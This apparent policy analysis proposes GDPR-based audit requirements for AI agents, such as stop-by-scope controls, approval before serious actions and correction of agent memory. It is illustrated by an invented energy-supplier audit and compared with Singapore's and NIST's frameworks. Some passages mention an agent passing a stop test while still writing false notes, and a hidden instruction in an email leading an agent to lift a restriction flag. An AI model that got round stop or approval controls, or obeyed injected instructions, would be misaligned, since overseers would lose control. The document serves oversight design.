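In the tables, codes beginning with M61 are measures from the DSK's module on correction (*Baustein 61 „Berichtigen“*), and those beginning with M62 are from its module on restriction. Codes beginning with B are sections of the DSK's SDM handbook, such as B1.15 on intervening in automated decisions.

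### Requirements that carry over almost unchanged

These four concern requests, dates and records, so they depend little on how the agent reaches its answers.

| Requirement | Objects | Time limit | Evidence | Test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Contact point: when someone complains or makes a request on any channel, the controller must open a case and name a person to contact | Every inbox and chat the agent reads | Before the agent's next reply to that person | Case number and arrival time | Send complaints that never mention the GDPR, on each channel | GDPR Art. 12(2); M61.P12 |
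| 2. Deadlines: when a request arrives, the controller must track it and answer it | All open requests | Without undue delay, at most one month, with two more in complex cases | Times of arrival, correction and answer | Compare sampled cases with the mail server's timestamps | GDPR Art. 12(3); M61.P10 |
| 3. Disclosure log: when the agent sends personal data outside, the controller must log what went to whom, and tell those recipients about later corrections | Emails, forms, tool calls and requests to the model | Log at sending; tell recipients within one working day of a correction | Log entries and notices | Take items from a recipient's files and look for them in the log | GDPR Art. 19; M61.S09, P09, P17 |
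| 4. Restriction flag: when someone disputes data, the controller must keep the agent from using them until a person records a result | Databases, memory, search index and queued actions | One hour | Times of dispute and flag | Dispute a test entry, then check what the agent retrieves | GDPR Art. 18; M62.S01, S02 |

Some details differ for agents. The supplier has to make sure that a complaint reaches a person even if the model classifies it as small talk. The disclosure log has to include the company that hosts the model, because requests to the model can contain customers' data.

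The one-hour limit is the weakest number here, because an agent that takes four actions a minute can take 240 in that hour, and one of them could be referring the customer to debt collectors. The flag therefore also needs requirement 8, which makes serious actions wait for approval.

Module 61 adds that a controller that refuses a correction must give its reasons and tell the person that they can complain to an authority or go to court. An auditor can check this by reading a small sample of refusal letters. The controller must also have rules on who informs the person and how, so the supplier cannot leave this up to the agent.

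### Requirements that need new definitions

| Requirement | Objects | Time limit | Evidence | Test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Halt by scope: when an authorised person orders a stop for one person's data, a tool, a task, an agent or all agents, the controller must prevent further actions within that scope | Running calls, sub-agents, open approvals, queues and credentials | Before the next tool call; nothing queued may go out | Times of the order and of the last action to take effect | Stop the agent with parallel calls, a sub-agent and an overnight job under way | GDPR Art. 18, 21, 58; B3 |
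| 6. Correction everywhere: when the controller corrects a fact, it must also correct every copy and every note based on it, and keep the error from returning | Databases, memory, summaries, indexes and backups | One working day; backups before anyone uses them | List of corrections and places changed | Compare a corrected test account with one that never had the error, also after background jobs and a restore | GDPR Art. 16; M61.D02, S10, P07 |
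| 7. Decision record: when the agent decides against someone, the controller must save what the model received, its instructions and version, the tool calls and any reviewer's steps | Refusals, referrals, and requests that ended without an answer | At the decision; delete once nobody can contest it | The record | Have someone who was not involved reconstruct a decision | GDPR Art. 5(2), 15, 22; B1.8, B1.15 |
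| 8. Approval first: when the agent proposes an action with serious effects on someone, the controller must block it until a person approves | A written list of such actions | Before the action | Approval linked to the action | Compare actions at the receiving end with approvals, and look for a way around the block | GDPR Art. 22, 25; B1.15 |
| 9. Undo list: before switching on a tool, the controller must record whether its effects are reversible and how to offset them | Every tool that changes something outside the agent | Before first use | The list | Carry out each remedy on a test account | GDPR Art. 25; B1.22 |

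"Action" needs a definition as broad as the Spanish authority's, which includes changes to the agent's long-term memory. If the supplier counted only referrals and payments, its agent could pass a stop test while still writing false notes.

Defining what counts as an error is harder, though Module 61 helps with some borderline cases. An entry that documents the situation on a certain date, as in a land register, is not wrong just because the situation has since changed. The decision record may therefore keep the line "On 3 March the billing record showed two months' arrears", which is true even though the customer owed nothing. The agent must not treat that line as information about her debts.

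Incomplete data can also be wrong if they create a false impression. A note that the customer "asked for more time to pay" may need correcting if it leaves out that nothing was overdue.

Judgements are harder to check than facts. For medical records, the DSK separates provable facts, such as the date of an examination, from a doctor's professional assessment, which an outside expert body would usually have to settle. The agent's label "unreliable payer" is also an assessment. An auditor can check that the supplier removed the false arrears and had the agent reassess the customer, but not whether the new label is fair.

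The undo list has the weakest legal basis of the twelve, because the GDPR contains no general right to have an action undone. The requirement can be derived from the duties to design for people's rights and to reduce the effects of a breach, but a supplier could reasonably dispute that. Putting the requirement in a contract would be safer.

### Requirements without a clear pass mark

| Requirement | Objects | Time limit | Evidence | Test | Source |
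|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10. Meaningful review: when someone contests a decision, the controller must have a person who did not approve it, and who can change it, reconsider it and give reasons | The decision and what followed from it | One month; no further action meanwhile | What the reviewer opened, decided and wrote | Contest planted errors and count how many the reviewers overturn | GDPR Art. 22(3); B1.15 |
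| 11. True explanation: when someone asks why, the controller must name the facts that determined the result | The data and rules used | One month | The explanation and the test runs behind it | Rerun the case without those facts | GDPR Art. 15(1)(h) |
| 12. Erasure from weights: when someone is entitled to erasure and a model was trained on their data, the controller for the training must retrain the model or prove that unlearning worked | Every version of the model in use | A filter within one working day; no defensible figure for the rest | Training records and test results | Check whether anyone can still tell that the data were used | GDPR Art. 17; B1.12 |

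Each of these requirements has a part that a supplier can clearly fail. For example, a supplier fails the review requirement if nobody there has the power to change a refusal. Tests of the remaining parts produce a rate or a probability, so somebody has to decide what level is enough.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends tracking how often human reviewers override an agent and how long they take. It says a low override rate "may signal" rubber-stamping and short response times may signal fatigue. This is a sensible use of the override rate, because it prompts someone to look more closely without making the rate a target.

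### Three tests at the energy supplier

Suppose an auditor visits the supplier and tests requirements 4, 6 and 10. All the figures are invented.

To test the restriction flag, the auditor sets up 20 test accounts with false arrears and disputes each entry, ten by email and ten by phone. The supplier flags all of them within 40 minutes. An hour after the last dispute, the auditor requests a payment plan for every account. The agent hands all 20 requests to a clerk, and its retrieval log shows that no flagged entry reached the model. A dummy collection agency receives nothing that night or the next day. The supplier passes, but 20 successes do not rule out a fault that affects up to about one case in seven, so the auditor should report the number of trials with the result.

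To test correction, the auditor sends proof that one of these accounts owes nothing. A clerk corrects the billing record, deletes the agent's note and lifts the flag. The auditor then compares the account with a matching one that never had arrears. That afternoon, the agent grants a plan in 19 of 20 runs for each account. The next morning, it grants one in 19 of 20 runs for the matching account but only 6 of 20 for the corrected one. Overnight, a background job has read the old emails and written a new note about "previous arrears". The supplier fails the test, although the clerk followed the procedure and the paperwork is complete. To fix this, the supplier has to make the job check the list of corrections before it writes anything.

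To test review, the auditor contests 20 refusals based on planted errors. The reviewers overturn 17 of them, or 85%, and the supplier's own target is 80%. But with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 95%, so the test doesn't show whether the supplier meets its target. If the reviewers continued to overturn 85%, the auditor would need about 250 cases for the whole range to be above 80%.

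An unclear result needs a consequence, because otherwise a supplier could avoid failing by keeping its tests small. Under Module 61, an entry that nobody can prove right or wrong stays restricted. By analogy, the supplier could be required to have a second person check every contested refusal until it has results from enough cases. The cost of these checks would give the supplier a reason to collect those results.

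### Where the requirements conflict

The decision record and the disclosure log conflict with data minimisation. IMDA advises organisations to make sure nobody can delete records of an agent's failures. An EU supplier that followed this literally would keep its customers' emails, including remarks about illness, for as long as the log existed.

One of IMDA's case studies suggests a way to keep a permanent log and still delete personal data. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, uses an agent for its payroll. It keeps salaries and bank details in a protected hardware environment, gives the agent only reference numbers, and records each step in a ledger that nobody can alter. The energy supplier could similarly keep a permanent log entry showing that the agent read record 4471 at 09:14, and store the content separately so that it can delete the content once nobody can contest the decision. The reference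 number remains personal data as long as anyone can link it to the customer.

Module 61 also permits the controller to use the data in its disclosure log only to tell recipients about corrections. The agent therefore shouldn't be able to search the log for clues about who pays late.

Identity checks, such as the strict ones in Module 61 for high-risk data, conflict with easy access. They can also mean collecting more data from someone who may be complaining about data collection, because the DSK considers it useful to store details that identify the requester.

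The supplier can reduce this conflict by matching the check to the damage an impostor could do. Freezing the customer's referral for a few days does little harm, so an ordinary email should be enough. To remove the arrears, the supplier mainly needs proof of payment, whoever sends it. The supplier should insist on strong proof of identity before sending a copy of her file to a new address, because a stranger could be asking for it.

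Stop controls are also attractive to attackers. Someone who gains access to the central stop can cut off every customer who relies on the agent. Someone without access could send thousands of fake disputes and freeze the supplier's debt collection. IMDA recommends refusing actions by default when the approval system fails. This protects the energy customer but lets an attacker halt the agent by disabling the approval system.

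For high-risk data, Module 61 requires anyone making a correction to prove their identity with two factors, such as a card and a PIN. Not every stop should require this, because a clerk who has left the card at home may have only seconds to act. It would be better to let any trained clerk stop one case or one tool without the two-factor check, but require it for stopping all agents and for every restart. A wrongful stop would then last until someone with a card arrives, so the supplier also needs staff who can take over urgent work. The agent should have no access to these controls, because a hidden instruction in an email could cause it to lift a flag.

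### How do frameworks outside the EU compare?

Singapore's framework is the closest counterpart. It is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. IMDA recommends having ways to take malfunctioning agents offline and requiring approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It prefers fixed limits in the surrounding software to instructions in the prompt. It also recommends giving users a human contact if they are unhappy with a decision. This would help the energy customer because she wrote to the agent herself.

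A case study from the software company Dayos shows how an organisation can apply this. The company's agent handles about 60% of support tickets on its own, mostly reversible matters such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample afterwards. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposal. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The energy supplier could use its undo list to sort its own cases the same way.

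The main difference is that IMDA says organisations "should consider" most measures and leaves them to set their own alert thresholds. That suits a guide for companies of every size, but it means two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same supplier.

In the United States, NIST started a programme on agents in February 2026. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the programme's three areas of work: industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. The law firm Pillsbury reports that NIST's cybersecurity centre has also released a concept paper on identifying and authorising agents. Such identification could support halts by scope, since a supplier can revoke one agent's access only if it can tell that agent apart from the others.

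NIST is also adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI, and proposes separate sets for single agents and for groups of agents. It renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* in October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". By then, it had published a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI. NIST says the controls focus on confidentiality, integrity and availability, so they should help protect a stop button from attackers but may do less for a customer who wants a false entry corrected. Parnes (2026) has since argued, in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, that NIST's AI safety playbook leaves victims exposed.

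### What do developers disclose?

A supplier choosing an agent would like to know which of these requirements the product can meet. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for such information on 30 widely used agents in public documents and correspondence with developers.

| Draft requirement | What the index found for 30 agents |
|---|---|
| Contact point | 21 have no documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with AI |
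| Halt by scope | 20 document a way to pause or stop; 4 that run autonomously document none |
| Decision record | 10 provide detailed traces of their actions, and 6 only summarise their reasoning |
| Approval first | Practice varies; 4 browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as payments |

On some business platforms, the only options are to stop all agents or withdraw the whole deployment. The energy supplier could meet requirement 5 with such a product only by building its own controls around it. Two of the five browser agents gave users no way to step in during a task.

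These figures probably understate what the products can do. Staufer and colleagues recorded what developers had documented by the end of 2025 and did not test the agents, so an agent may have a stop function that its developer has not described publicly. Only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments, and many of the products will have changed since. But a buyer who has to rely on public documents has no more information than the researchers, who found none for 135 of 240 entries on safety.

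### Do checklists reward paperwork?

The index gives critics of checklists some support, because companies seem to find it easier to supply certificates than evidence of how their agents behave. Only five of the 30 agents had no documented compliance standard, but 25 had no published results from internal safety tests and 23 had no information on testing by outsiders. For example, HubSpot lists certifications for its business agents and names the firm that did penetration testing, but doesn't give the firm's methods or results.

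The draft requirements try to avoid this by making the test result decide whether a supplier passes. In the sample audit, the supplier failed on correction even though its paperwork was in order. Such tests are practical. IMDA describes how the consultancy Knovel checked whether an agent at the property company CDL kept to limits on data access. Knovel combined seven user accounts with four subject areas and asked indirect questions about areas the account was not allowed to see. It then compared the answers with those given to authorised users. An auditor could test a restriction flag in much the same way.

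Testing is expensive, though, and a firm with five employees and a rented agent will not set up a dummy collection agency for this. If every small firm had to prove everything itself, most would probably produce documents and hope that nobody checked them. The provider should therefore test the shared functions once for all its customers, and each customer should test only its own settings and staff.

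This also answers part of Reed and colleagues' objection that placing the whole burden on one party in the supply chain makes that party liable for things it can neither know nor control. They would keep the user of the AI primarily responsible but allocate duties according to each party's contribution, knowledge and control. For requirements 3 to 9, the software company would have to build the functions and the energy supplier would have to use them.

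### Will the thresholds age, and do they cover the right harms?

An hour is a long time for an agent today and may seem absurdly long in two years. Guidance can change quickly. Singapore's IMDA published version 1.5 of its guidance only four months after the launch, with feedback from more than 60 companies. About half of the draft requirements avoid this problem by setting an order of events, such as approval before the action. The remaining numbers belong in an annex that an authority can revise each year without reopening the rest.

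Test results also go out of date, because an agent that passed in January may be running on a different model in March. IMDA suggests defining in advance which events trigger a new review, such as a model update, a changed tool, a new business context or a drop in performance. The supplier should repeat the stop and correction tests after any of these events.

A more fundamental objection is that data protection does not cover most of the harm agents can do. An agent can delete a company's software or lose its money without mishandling anyone's personal data.

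This objection is right about the law, since the GDPR does not cover the supplier's electricity-trading agent. But halt by scope, approval first and the undo list would work almost unchanged for that agent, because the technology does not depend on whose data are involved. A company that has built them for its customers would be foolish not to use them to protect its own money. Most of the other requirements are of little use where there is no data subject, so it would be misleading to present the twelve as a general safety standard.

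### How could certification and contracts carry them?

Article 42 of the GDPR provides for voluntary certification of data processing. An authority or an accredited body checks the processing against approved criteria and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. The DSK says the SDM and its catalogue of measures can serve as a basis for such certifications, so someone could submit requirements like these for approval as criteria.

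A certified supplier would remain fully responsible for its processing, but an authority must take an approved certification into account when it considers a fine. A certified processor can also use the certificate to help show customers that it offers sufficient guarantees.

Certification covers only processing operations by controllers and processors. A software company that hosts the agent for the supplier could have that service certified. One that only sells software for the supplier's own servers probably could not, though it may be the only party able to build a proper stop function. Three years is also too long for a system that changes every few months, so the criteria would need triggers for a new review like IMDA's. Requirements 10 to 12 should appear on the certificate as measured results with the number of cases, since "passed" alone would not show how uncertain the results are.

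A contract can bind companies that certification doesn't cover, and it can be used before an authority has approved certification criteria. Module 61 already requires the controller to include in the contract a processor's duties to help with corrections. IMDA advises buyers to ask outside providers for features such as a separate identity for each agent and logs of its tool calls. If these are missing, it advises buyers to consider another product or give the agent less access. The pharmaceutical company MSD, for example, confines agents built into outside software to that software by default.

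A clause for the energy supplier could read:

"The contractor shall provide a function that stops any single tool. After a stop, no new or queued action by that tool may take effect. The customer may test this on dummy accounts at any time without notice. If a test fails, the contractor shall switch the tool off until the contractor has repaired the fault and the customer has repeated the test."

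The supplier should run the test before making the first payment, when it has the most leverage. A small supplier may have little leverage even then, but several could agree on the same clause and buy together. Public bodies could do so more easily, since they already publish their requirements when they invite bids. Once a software company has built the function for one large customer, it has little reason to withhold it from others.
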